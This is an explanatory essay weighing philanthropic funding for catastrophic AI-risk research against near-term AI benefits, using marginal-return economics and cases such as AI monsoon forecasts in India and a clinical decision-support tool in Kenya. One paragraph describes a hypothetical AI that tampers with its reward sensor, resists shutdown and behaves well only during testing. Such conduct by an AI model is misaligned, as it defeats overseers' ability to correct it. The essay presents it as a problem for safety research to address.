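# Should philanthropy fund long-term AI risk or the near-term benefits that industry already pursues?

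## The choice a donor faces and the argument from commercial incentives

Donors who care about artificial intelligence (AI) can fund two broad kinds of work. One brings AI's benefits to people sooner, through better diagnosis, tutoring or drug discovery. The other lowers the chance that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe. For example, a donor with $10 million might have to choose between two proposals that would each use the whole sum. In the first, a team of doctors and engineers wants to build an AI tool that reads chest X-rays in clinics that have no radiologist. In the second, a group of computer scientists wants to study how to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

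The X-ray tool is a near-term benefit, one that people can expect within a few years. The control research addresses long-term AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe or permanently worsens humanity's future. "Long-term" refers to how long the damage would last, though its cause may be only years away.

According to one common argument, the donor should pick the research, because companies already have good reason to build the X-ray tool and nobody makes money by preventing a catastrophe.

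### What one more dollar changes

The donor needs to know what the next $10 million would change, which can differ greatly from what the average dollar in a field has achieved. Economists call the next dollar spent the marginal dollar. Vaccination, for example, has saved an enormous number of lives per dollar, but buying more vaccine does little in a district where every child is already vaccinated.

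Displacement is one reason a gift can change less than it seems to. Suppose an imaging company had planned to spend $6 million on the same X-ray tool but drops the plan when it hears of the donor's $10 million gift. Then $6 million of the gift replaces company money, and only $4 million adds to spending on the tool. The company's $6 million goes to another product or back to shareholders, and the donor has no say in which. A gift can also displace a later product. If the company would have launched an equally good tool two years later, the gift only lets people use such a tool two years sooner.

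Externalities and public goods also explain why companies might underspend on safety. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the price. If a company's AI system causes a catastrophe, its shareholders lose at most their stake in it, and everyone else bears the rest of the loss. A public good is something people can enjoy without paying and without using it up. A published method for keeping AI systems under control is a fair example, since rivals can copy it without having paid toward it.

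Grantmakers often compare causes by three criteria. Importance is the size of the problem. Neglectedness is how few resources it receives relative to that size, and tractability is how much of it extra resources would solve. One way to combine them is to multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good from solving 1% of the problem) × (share of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (percentage rise in resources that one dollar buys)

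The last factor measures neglectedness. An extra $10 million doubles the budget of a field that spends $10 million a year but adds only 0.1% to that of a field that spends $10 billion. But because the factors are multiplied, a very small value for any of them greatly lowers the product, so neglect is never a sufficient reason to give.

### The argument and what would defeat it

Written out, the case for the research runs as follows.

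1. Companies profit from AI's benefits and will pursue them.
2. A donation toward those benefits mostly adds little or replaces company money.
3. Nobody profits enough from reducing catastrophic risk to pay for the amount of work the world needs.
4. Governments will not fill the gap.
5. Donors can buy useful work on the risk.
6. So the marginal dollar does more good on risk than on near-term benefits.

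Premises 1 to 4 are about neglectedness and premise 5 is about tractability, but none of them establishes how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion could accept all five and still fund the X-ray tool. The argument therefore needs a separate case for the importance of AI risk.

Premise 1 would fail for any benefit if the company that creates it captures little of its value. Benefits to clinics whose patients cannot pay are the obvious candidates. Premise 2 can fail even where premise 1 holds, because the premises describe a whole category of benefits, while a donor funds a specific project within it. Companies might invest heavily in AI diagnosis and still skip the clinics the donor has in mind. A record of grants that produced tools no company had planned, or that produced tools many years sooner, would be strong evidence against premise 2.

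If customers pay for safety, then somebody profits from it, which casts doubt on premise 3. Fortune (2026), in a commentary on an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, observed that many of the company's steps against catastrophic risk have also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses value. That is a journalist's judgement about one company, and it concerns the part of safety work that improves the product. It would be stronger evidence against the premise if companies spent heavily on work that no customer would notice, such as research on systems that nobody has built yet, and gave away the results.

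Premise 4 can be settled by checking budgets and statutes. The gap would close if public programmes were large enough to pay for the research that scientists want to do, or if laws made companies do the work at their own expense. Premise 5 fails if grants leave the risk unchanged or increase it. Evidence on that is the hardest to find, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented.

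### Where the argument comes from

The pieces appeared separately, over about ten years, and the early versions differ from the one above in ways that matter.

In 2014 GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed computer scientists about the social effects of AI and published notes in its own words. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) contains a strong form of premise 1. Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, called the economic incentives to improve AI "immense". He said a company could gain billions of dollars from a marginal improvement in an algorithm, and the pressure would grow as more industries adopted the technology. He expected a race like the one for nuclear weapons, with regulators struggling to keep up.

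Russell also thought that hardly anyone was studying the risks, but his reasons had little to do with profit. The subject had a reputation as science fiction, and experts who had built their careers on AI's benefits tended to hear warnings as an attack on the field. Most of them were busy with more immediate problems, and the international community had no central body to set guidelines. These are mostly facts about academic culture, which can change even if the profit motive doesn't, so the neglect Russell described could shrink even if premise 3 remained true. He also thought the field lacked a technical framework more than it lacked money. He suggested starting with a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, and thought government science agencies might provide funding some years later.

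Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University saw the incentives differently. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he described large economic value in automating tasks that machines can do better than people, but much less in automating what people already do well. There might therefore be no strong incentive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with something like the full range of human abilities. If he was right, companies would keep making narrow tools such as the X-ray reader, while the systems that could escape control would come late or never. Premise 1 would still hold, but a donor would have much less risk to reduce.

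The market has since provided evidence against Dietterich's view. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell general-purpose models, at $100 billion by July 2026. Revenue is not profit, and today's models may fall short of what Dietterich meant by general intelligence. Still, given that figure, the incentive to make AI more general does not look weak.

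GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) listed ways a philanthropist could address the risks: technical research on making advanced systems predictable and aligned with their makers' goals, research in law, economics and policy, and education. The field was tiny. Two of its main institutes each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research grants, an amount the donor with the two proposals could have matched.

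In May 2016 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) would make the subject a major priority. He assessed it against each of the three criteria. On importance, he worried most that people would misuse a very powerful technology and that a capable system would cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think such an accident was likely overall, but he thought the stakes were high enough that even a modest probability made the cause an outlier in importance. This reasoning supplies the step missing from the numbered argument.

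Karnofsky expected AI's consequences to be positive on balance, and named medical diagnosis first among the gains. Open Philanthropy would concentrate on risks because they seemed the part of AI research that was "most neglected at the moment". He observed that AI research in 2016 was a large field with significant corporate funding, most of it aimed at something other than risk. He did not claim that companies would deliver the benefits unaided or that they could never profit from safety, and he allowed that AI labs might end up doing all the relevant safety work themselves.

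Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, but conversations about concrete technical problems helped to change his mind. One of his examples shows what the donor's $10 million might pay for. Engineers can train a system to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in an Atari game. A much more capable system with access to the real world could get a higher reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, then avoiding being shut down so that nobody repairs the sensor. The system might need a lot of real-world data to find this strategy, so it could pass every test and misbehave only after release. Researchers can look now for training methods that do not reward such behaviour.

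Even so, Karnofsky found few grants ready to make, and he regarded senior staff time as scarcer than money. He also thought a donor could easily do harm, for instance by contributing to exaggerated press coverage that led to premature regulation. By his own account, premise 5 was the weakest part of his case in 2016.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) makes the commercial half of the argument explicitly. It gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had talked more about AI's risks than its benefits. The first is leverage. He argues that powerful market forces drive the technology and "many (not all) of its benefits", while the risks are "not predetermined" and people's actions can greatly change their likelihood. The other three reasons concern tone, as he wanted to avoid sounding like a propagandist, a prophet or a science-fiction enthusiast.

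Amodei was explaining what the head of an AI company should talk about, but the same reasoning readily applies to what a donor should fund. His "not all" also concedes a point that can be used against premises 1 and 2. The same essay lists what holds medicine back even when intelligence is plentiful: the time that experiments on living cells take, a shortage of good data, and the bureaucracy of clinical trials. A donor could pay for better data, which a more capable model does not automatically provide.

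These sources should not be counted as independent. GiveWell's 2015 overview lists Amodei as one of its scientific advisers, and another of those advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, had sat in on the Russell interview. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. The argument has to be judged on the evidence for its premises, because the number of prominent people who have endorsed some version of it adds little.

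### How "long-term" changed its meaning

In 2014, "long-term" AI risk meant risk that was expected to be far off as well as to have lasting consequences. Russell recalled that a few years earlier an expert panel had dismissed the whole subject as too distant to be of present concern. Karnofsky thought it plausible that transformative AI, which he defined as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, was more than 100 years off. But he gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years (by 2036), and said he would have ranked the cause lower without a real chance in that window.

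Forecasts from 2026 mostly give earlier dates, but they vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run in April and May. It used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly 20% by 2039, not far from Karnofsky's floor of 10% by 2036.

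At the other end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group revised its forecast after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors.

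The two milestones differ, and an automated AI researcher could come well before a system that beats professionals in every desk job. The survey also closed before the autumn's news. But these differences can hardly explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050. The recent record favours the faster forecasts. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record at forecasting world events) had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites data from inside OpenAI showing that the length of real tasks AI completes reliably grew far more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts imply. Benchmarks favour neatly defined problems, and ordinary research is messier. A donor therefore has reason to take 2027 seriously,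 but not to base all their giving on it.

A catastrophe in the next few years would strike people alive now, including the patients in the X-ray clinics, so the donor need not care about distant generations to fund the research. Faster progress also makes it more likely that some company's general-purpose model will soon read X-rays well without any gift, which supports premise 2. But premise 5 becomes harder to defend, because the steady support that Karnofsky wanted philanthropy to give a growing field is work he called "necessarily slow". A fellowship whose graduates begin work in 2029 makes sense if AGI comes in 2050, but it would be nearly useless against a danger that arrives in 2027.

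## How much of AI's social value companies capture

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on capital investments, which are long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, according to the October company guidance added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Fitzgerald's January total was a little over $640 billion. By the end of September the four had spent $497 billion, almost exactly as much cash as their operations generated, according to a Turkish financial site's report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Most of this money buys chips and server sites, but some of it has nothing to do with AI.

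AI developers' sales are smaller but growing fast. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50% in three months, and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic told the US securities regulator in a filing that its annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI was pitching investors on $50 billion in the same month. The two figures add up to $131 billion, compared with the $100 billion that Todd counted in July. The sum is rough because the companies count revenue differently. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* explains that Anthropic books the full price of certain sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI books only its own share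 of some of them.

OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter and Anthropic lost $567 million, according to a Russian technology site's report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Their investors are funding these losses because they expect profits later.

All this supports premise 1, at least for benefits that somebody will pay for. It doesn't establish premise 2, because we can't infer the value of the next dollar from the size of a budget. Another $10 million could still be useful in an industry that spends hundreds of billions.

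### The last dollar a company spends

Imagine that a company ranks its possible AI projects by profit per dollar. It funds them from the top of the list and stops when the next dollar would bring back exactly $1, after allowing for the time it has to wait. Suppose also that the company's return is a fixed share, *a*, of what a project is worth to everyone, including the company itself. This is the capture share. If *a* is 0.2, the $1 that the company gets back is a fifth of the total, so the total is $5:

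social value of the last dollar = 1 / *a* = 1 / 0.2 = $5

The company turns down the next project because it would return only 99 cents per dollar spent, even though society would gain $4.95. A company stops at this point whether it spends $200,000 or $200 billion in total, and a donor who funds the next project in either case buys nearly $5 of social value per dollar. So even when industry spends heavily, one more dollar can have a very high social return.

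AI companies in 2026 may not stop investing when the last dollar brings them exactly $1. If they are overconfident and it brings them only 60 cents, its social value is $0.60 / 0.2 = $3. Some investors seem to fear that the companies are overspending. *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times) reports that the four big spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together spent about $45 billion more in the quarter than their operations earned. But slower growth in Google's search business also contributed to the fall, and stock markets are often wrong about new technology.

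Shortages have the opposite effect. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A company that cannot buy all the computing power it wants has to stop spending while the next dollar would still earn it more than $1.

### Profit taken from rivals

A company profits from the new value it creates, but also by winning customers from competitors, which economists call business stealing. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) gives the example of a firm that learns to build a machine slightly more cheaply than anyone else. The firm may take over the whole market and earn an enormous return, although the world has gained only a slightly cheaper way to make the machine.

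Let *b* be the part of each dollar of the company's return that it takes from rivals. Only the remaining 1 − *b* reflects new value, so the formula becomes:

social value of the last dollar = (1 − *b*) / *a*

With *b* at 0.9, 10 cents of the company's dollar comes from new value. The company captures a fifth of the new value (a capture share of 0.2), so the new value is 50 cents. The company breaks even on the project, but society loses half of the money. At this capture share, the last dollar becomes a net loss to society once *b* passes 0.8.

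An AI developer might come close to that if it spent heavily to release a model two months before a competitor released a nearly identical one. It would win the competitor's customers, but users would gain only two months' use of the model. Russell told GiveWell that he expected a slightly better algorithm to earn billions of dollars, and some of that money may also come from winning competitors' customers. When a slight edge decides who gets the market, a developer can earn far more from that edge than it is worth to users. Jones and Summers list a related waste, duplication, in which several teams pay separately to reach the same result.

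The size of *b* for AI is uncertain, but revenue offers some clues. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's because Anthropic's growth partly reflects its overtaking of OpenAI. Their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Customers switching between the two companies could not have produced that rise, and both companies grew by almost half in the third quarter. Some of the new revenue may still come at the expense of search engines or software firms. Alphabet's managers have conceded that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links do.

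These totals also describe the average dollar of investment, and the marginal dollar may differ. The first few hundred billion dollars may have created a market, while the latest billion may mostly help developers keep up with each other. If so, *b* at the margin would be much higher than the industry's growth suggests.

The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* reports that the investor Dan Niles sees price competition increasing and operating margins falling at both companies. A price cut wins customers from rivals, which raises *b*, but it also leaves more of the value with users, which lowers *a*. If a price war moves *b* from 0.5 to 0.7 and *a* from 0.2 to 0.1, the social value of the last dollar rises from $2.50 to $3.00, even though a larger share of the profit is now taken from rivals. Falling margins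 hurt shareholders, but they are not evidence that AI has become less useful to everyone else.

### Money that the company would have spent anyway

Let *d* be the part of a donation that displaces company money:

social value of a donated dollar = (1 − *d*)(1 − *b*) / *a*

If *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.5, a donated dollar adds 50 cents of spending. Each added dollar is worth $2.50 to society, so the donation yields $1.25. The results vary greatly with all three quantities:

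| Capture share *a* | Taken from rivals *b* | Displaced *d* | Social value of a donated dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | $5.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | $0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | $0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $0.50 |

A donation is worth more than it costs when (1 − *d*)(1 − *b*) is greater than *a*. A low capture share makes this condition easier to meet, but if rivalry and displacement are both heavy, it can fail even at a capture share of 2%.

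The formula slightly understates the donation's value because it ignores the company money that the donation frees. A company that has already funded every project worth at least its cost to the company has no reason to fund more, so the savings benefit its shareholders. Donors who want to help patients will probably ignore that gain. A company that is short of cash might instead spend the savings on another good project. In that case, society loses little, and the donor mainly loses the choice of project.

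### What economists have measured

Nobody can look up *a*, *b* and *d* for a given AI project, but economists have estimated how much of the value of innovation innovators capture across the whole economy. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) gives the best-known estimate, which is also the lowest. It compared profits with productivity growth in US business from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create. Putting 0.022 into 1 / *a* gives $45 per dollar, several times what other methods produce. The 2.2% is an average over half a century of innovations, many of which stayed useful long after competitors had copied them, and the share for the last project on a company's list may be quite different.

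Jones and Summers avoid tracing the profits from inventions altogether. In one thought experiment, a country stops all innovation for a year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, which in the United States is about 2.7% of GDP (the country's total output). In return it runs a year behind for ever, so income per person is 1.8% lower in every later year, 1.8% being the long-run growth rate. With future income discounted at 5% a year, a permanent loss of 1.8% is equivalent to losing 0.018 / 0.05 = 36% of one year's GDP today. The benefit of each research dollar is then:

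(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = $13.30

The costs include failed projects, and business stealing cancels out because one firm's gain in output offsets another's loss. A donor who starts from such a figure should reduce it for displacement, but also reducing it by 1 − *b* would count business stealing twice.

Jones and Summers then consider why $13.30 might be too high. If the benefits took 20 years to arrive, the return would be $4.90. New ideas may also be useless until firms build them into new equipment, just as a better chip design is useless until someone makes the chips. Including the cost of that equipment lowers the return to between $4.00 and $5.30. This version probably fits AI in 2026 best, because so much of the spending goes into buildings and hardware. Other corrections raise the return, since GDP largely misses the value of longer lives and price statistics understate improvements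 in quality. Jones and Summers give about $5 as a conservative estimate and think $10 or even $20 is possible.

These are averages, and a donor needs the marginal figure. Jones and Summers estimate it with a model in which research can become harder as knowledge grows and each additional researcher can add less. The marginal return ranges from $3.70 to $11.40, depending on assumptions that the data do not settle. In the least favourable case, doubling all research spending would raise its output by only 17%. These estimates all start from the uncorrected $13.30. Jones and Summers do not apply the equipment correction to the least favourable case, but doing so would lower the return to roughly $1.10 to $1.50. At that level, a donation would be worth no more than it costs if a third of it were lost to displacement.

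They also offer a reason to expect marginal returns closer to the average, which is that nobody can reliably predict which projects will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups had almost no relation to how the investments turned out. If funders cannot rank projects, the ones they reject may be nearly as good as the ones they accept. This argument is stronger for basic research than for a product with known customers, where a company can estimate sales fairly well.

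In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measured marginal returns more directly, by following individual firms. They estimated that the social return to research by US firms is at least twice the private return. To help separate cause from coincidence, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter how much research firms do for reasons unrelated to how promising it is. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*

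Their method works because a firm often learns from companies that are not its rivals. A maker of medical scanners and a maker of cameras for cars, for example, might hold similar patents but share no customers. The economists measured technological closeness by the fields in which two firms patent and commercial closeness by the industries in which they sell. They found that when firms with similar patents do more research, a firm's own market value and productivity rise. When firms with similar products do more research, its market value falls but its productivity hardly changes, as one would expect if rivals were taking its customers.

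Lucking and colleagues estimate a marginal social return to research of 57.7% and a marginal private return of 13.6%, a ratio of about 4.2. If the social and private returns last equally long, that ratio corresponds to (1 − *b*) / *a*. A ratio of 4.2 would be consistent with a capture share of 24% if there were no business stealing, or 12% if half of the private return came from rivals. The $5 in the first worked example is therefore realistic for American industry as a whole.

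The estimate is less precise than its decimals make it look. When the economists used only the changes in research spending explained by tax credits, the estimated effect of technologically similar firms' research on a company's market value shrank by two-thirds, perhaps because a boom in a technology raises both share prices and research budgets. The effect on productivity stayed about the same.

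Applying these estimates to AI requires a further assumption, that its returns resemble those of past innovation. Nordhaus's estimate and that of Jones and Summers are averages over the whole economy, and Lucking and colleagues studied 1,985 patenting firms over a period that ended years before general-purpose chatbots went on sale. Past output also doesn't reflect the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If an additional dollar of AI development makes such a catastrophe more likely, the expected harm must be subtracted from the social return, but none of these methods can estimate that harm.

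### Where a donor's $10 million could still matter

The four largest spenders plan to make $10 million of capital investment about every seven minutes in 2026. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss imply operating costs of nearly $21 billion in the third quarter, or about $10 million an hour. A $10 million gift towards more capable general-purpose models could not noticeably change when they arrive. That alone would not make it a bad gift, since if it returned $5 of benefit per dollar, it would do $50 million of good however much everyone else spent.

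It is a bad gift because it displaces other funding. According to Financial Express, Anthropic set out in November to raise roughly $58–64 billion by selling shares to the public, plus $26 billion from strategic investors. Its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading. A company with that much access to capital can already pay for any research it expects to be profitable. If it received $10 million from a donor, it would most likely raise $10 million less from investors. With *d* at 0.99, *b* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.2, each donated dollar would be worth 2.5 cents. Computing capacity is also scarce, so a developer that uses the gift to rent chips may take them from another developer. Premise 2 is very probably true of general AI capability.

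Basic research is a partial exception. Companies have little reason to pay for discoveries whose uses nobody can foresee, so a gift to a university group displaces less company funding. But the benefits tend to arrive slowly. Jones and Summers cite an estimate of about 20 years between academic research and productivity growth in the relevant industry, which is too long for a donor who wants near-term benefits.

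The tool for clinics without a radiologist is a better candidate. Suppose it costs $10 million to build and would be worth $30 million over ten years, mostly to patients, but the clinics are so poor that a company could get back only $3 million. The capture share is 0.1 and the company's return is 30 cents per dollar, far below the $1 at which it stops investing, so it builds nothing. Displacement and business stealing are close to zero, and each donated dollar yields 0.3 / 0.1 = $3. Nearly all of that has to come from benefits to patients. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms generate lower social returns because they work in technological niches, and other developers may likewise learn very little from a tool made for one kind of clinic.

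The gift is worth much less if a company would have served the same clinics later anyway. If cheaper general-purpose models would have let a company do so two years after the donor's tool came out, the $10 million buys only $6 million of value, and the donor would have done better to wait. A donor therefore needs to know what companies plan for these particular clinics and how soon, which can't be learned from industry spending totals.

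## Benefits of AI that companies leave unfunded

The strongest case for funding near-term benefits is that industry's spending on AI can make a gift worth more, as long as the gift buys something that companies won't. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and some of what they built is now free or costs pennies to use. But before a model can help a poor farmer or patient, somebody has to gather local data, find a way to reach people and test whether the result helps them. This work often costs far less than the model did, and a donor who pays for it gets the use of the model almost free.

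The people who benefit are alive now, and many are very poor. Researchers can also learn within a year or two whether a grant worked, whereas donors who try to prevent catastrophes rarely find out.

### Why companies pass over useful products

Some users are simply too poor, like the patients in the X-ray example, whose clinics could never repay what the tool cost to build.

Other products are hard to charge for even when users have some money. A farmer who buys a weather forecast can share it with the whole village. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) explains that each farmer is therefore unwilling to pay what the forecast is worth. Some firms do sell forecasts to agribusinesses or governments, and others give them away beside advertisements. Off-patent drugs have a similar problem. Any manufacturer can sell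 them, so a company that proves an old drug treats a second disease must share the new sales with rivals that paid nothing for the research.

Companies also tend to underfund shared data and tools. Rainfall records from one country can improve forecasts in the next, but whoever pays to collect them gets only part of the benefit. Google and the chipmaker Nvidia have both released weather models for anyone to run, though, so donors can't assume that companies never pay for things that everyone can use.

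Research can also take so long that the patent expires before the company has earned its money back. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, studied this problem in cancer drugs. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies tend to file before they begin trials. A drug that needs five years of trials would then have 15 years of protected sales, while one that needs 15 years of trials would have only five, even if it saves more lives.

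Cancer is useful for studying this effect because the length of a trial depends on how ill the patients are. To prove that a drug extends life, researchers have to wait until enough patients have died, which happens much sooner in trials for late-stage cancer than in those for early-stage cancer or prevention. The economists concluded that private investment is skewed away from longer projects and that the value of the lost years of life appears large. They blamed the fixed patent term and short-termism, meaning that firms care less about distant returns than society should. Early and late cancers also differ in other ways, such as how hard the science is, so the economists used several kinds of evidence because the pattern alone wouldn't prove the cause.

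They considered three remedies: subsidies for long projects, changes to patents, and trials that measure something other than death. If a blood test reliably predicted survival, for example, a trial could end years earlier. AI does little to shorten the wait for results. A model might suggest a preventive drug in an afternoon, but researchers would still need years to see who falls ill. A donor could pay for that long trial, or for research to show that a quicker measure is reliable.

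Finally, testing whether a product works can cost more than building it. Regulators require drug companies to run trials, but Kenya's medical device regulator decided that an AI tool for clinics, one of the cases below, fell outside its remit. A seller in that position can skip the trial. If it runs one anyway, a bad result hurts its sales and a good result helps every rival with a similar product.

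### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers who plant just after the monsoon rains begin get a long growing season, but planting too early can mean losing the seed in a dry spell. Many farmers listen for news that the monsoon has reached Kerala, in the far south, and assume it will move north at the usual pace.

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers a text message predicting, up to four weeks ahead, when steady rain would reach their area. The University of Chicago, whose researchers led the technical work, says the team tested seven forecasting models against nearly 60 monsoon seasons. Google's NeuralGCM and a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, did best. The team combined both with more than a century of Indian rainfall statistics to estimate the odds of rain arriving on different dates.

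The first season was hard to forecast because the monsoon reached Kerala by 24 May, much earlier than usual, then stalled for almost three weeks. According to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), both AI models predicted the early rain and the dry spell in forecasts based on conditions on 20 May. The Innovation Commission reports that no other forecast warned farmers of the pause.

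The Gates Foundation, the University of Chicago and AIM for Scale, an initiative backed by Gates and the United Arab Emirates, supported the technical work. The ministry already had the farmers' phone numbers and a system for texting them. The whole effort cost roughly $1 million, or about 2.7 cents per farmer, of which the messages accounted for less than half a cent. These figures exclude what Google and the European centre spent on their models.

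Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics, told the University of Chicago that such forecasts probably generate more than $100 for farmers for every dollar the government invests. The Innovation Commission gives a similar ratio for "many investments" of this kind. Both estimates come from people close to the programme. Kremer co-directs the team that made the forecasts and sits on the board of Precision Development, the nonprofit that designed the messages.

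Their evidence on benefits comes from earlier trials of other forecasts. In four randomised trials, farmers gained between $5 and $141 each. In a fifth, in the Indian state of Telangana, families who received a monsoon forecast ate 7% more. But farmers in a trial in Maharashtra didn't change their behaviour, possibly because they were getting up to a hundred messages a month about weather, prices and crops.

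A rough calculation can test the claim against the 2025 programme. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that 31–52% of farmers in telephone surveys in two states said they had adjusted their planting decisions. If only those farmers gained, and each gained $5, the average benefit per message would be $1.55 to $2.60, or about 57 to 96 times the cost. This estimate may be too low, because the trial averages probably include farmers who ignored their forecasts. It may also be too high, because people tend to tell surveyors that a free service was useful, and a changed plan doesn't always make money. But the programme covers its costs if one farmer in 185 gains $5, so it could fall far short of Kremer's ratio and still be an excellent use of money.

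Better evidence would need a comparison group that got no forecast. Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised roll-out in the state of Odisha, with a survey of 2,058 farmers. Farmers in 57 subdivisions of districts received recorded phone calls as well as texts, while those in 61 others received only texts. Because both groups got the forecast, comparing them can't measure its value, only what the calls added.

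India might eventually have built something similar without the gifts. In 2024 a pilot had already sent forecasts of total seasonal rainfall to 8.6 million farmers and forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to another 850,000, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. The donors may therefore have brought the AI version forward by a few years. The forecasts cost under three cents per farmer, so even one extra season of them was probably worth the money.

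The next gift is less likely to achieve as much. Agri Times (2026) reports that the Indian government regards the 2025 effort as a successful pilot, and the government can easily afford $1 million a year. The Asian Development Bank has committed $300 million to forecasts for farmers in Asia and the Pacific. A donor who pays for text messages in the next country might displace a development bank's money, even though no company was planning to pay. At India's cost per farmer, the donor with $10 million could in theory cover 370 million farmers, but that is far more than other countries could add quickly, and many of those countries have no list of farmers' phone numbers. The money would probably do more good if spent on testing models in neglected regions, training local forecasters and measuring what farmers gain.

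### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. Penda and its records supplier built AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes for mistakes during the visit by sending them, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green light means no problem, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one makes the clinician read a warning before going on.

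Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described a typical success in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors read the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. About 3.8% of patients in that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI employees ran the study. The tool also encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so some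 of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

A randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), then tested whether patients did better. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Staff phoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Kenyan family doctors then judged whether treatment had failed, for instance because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

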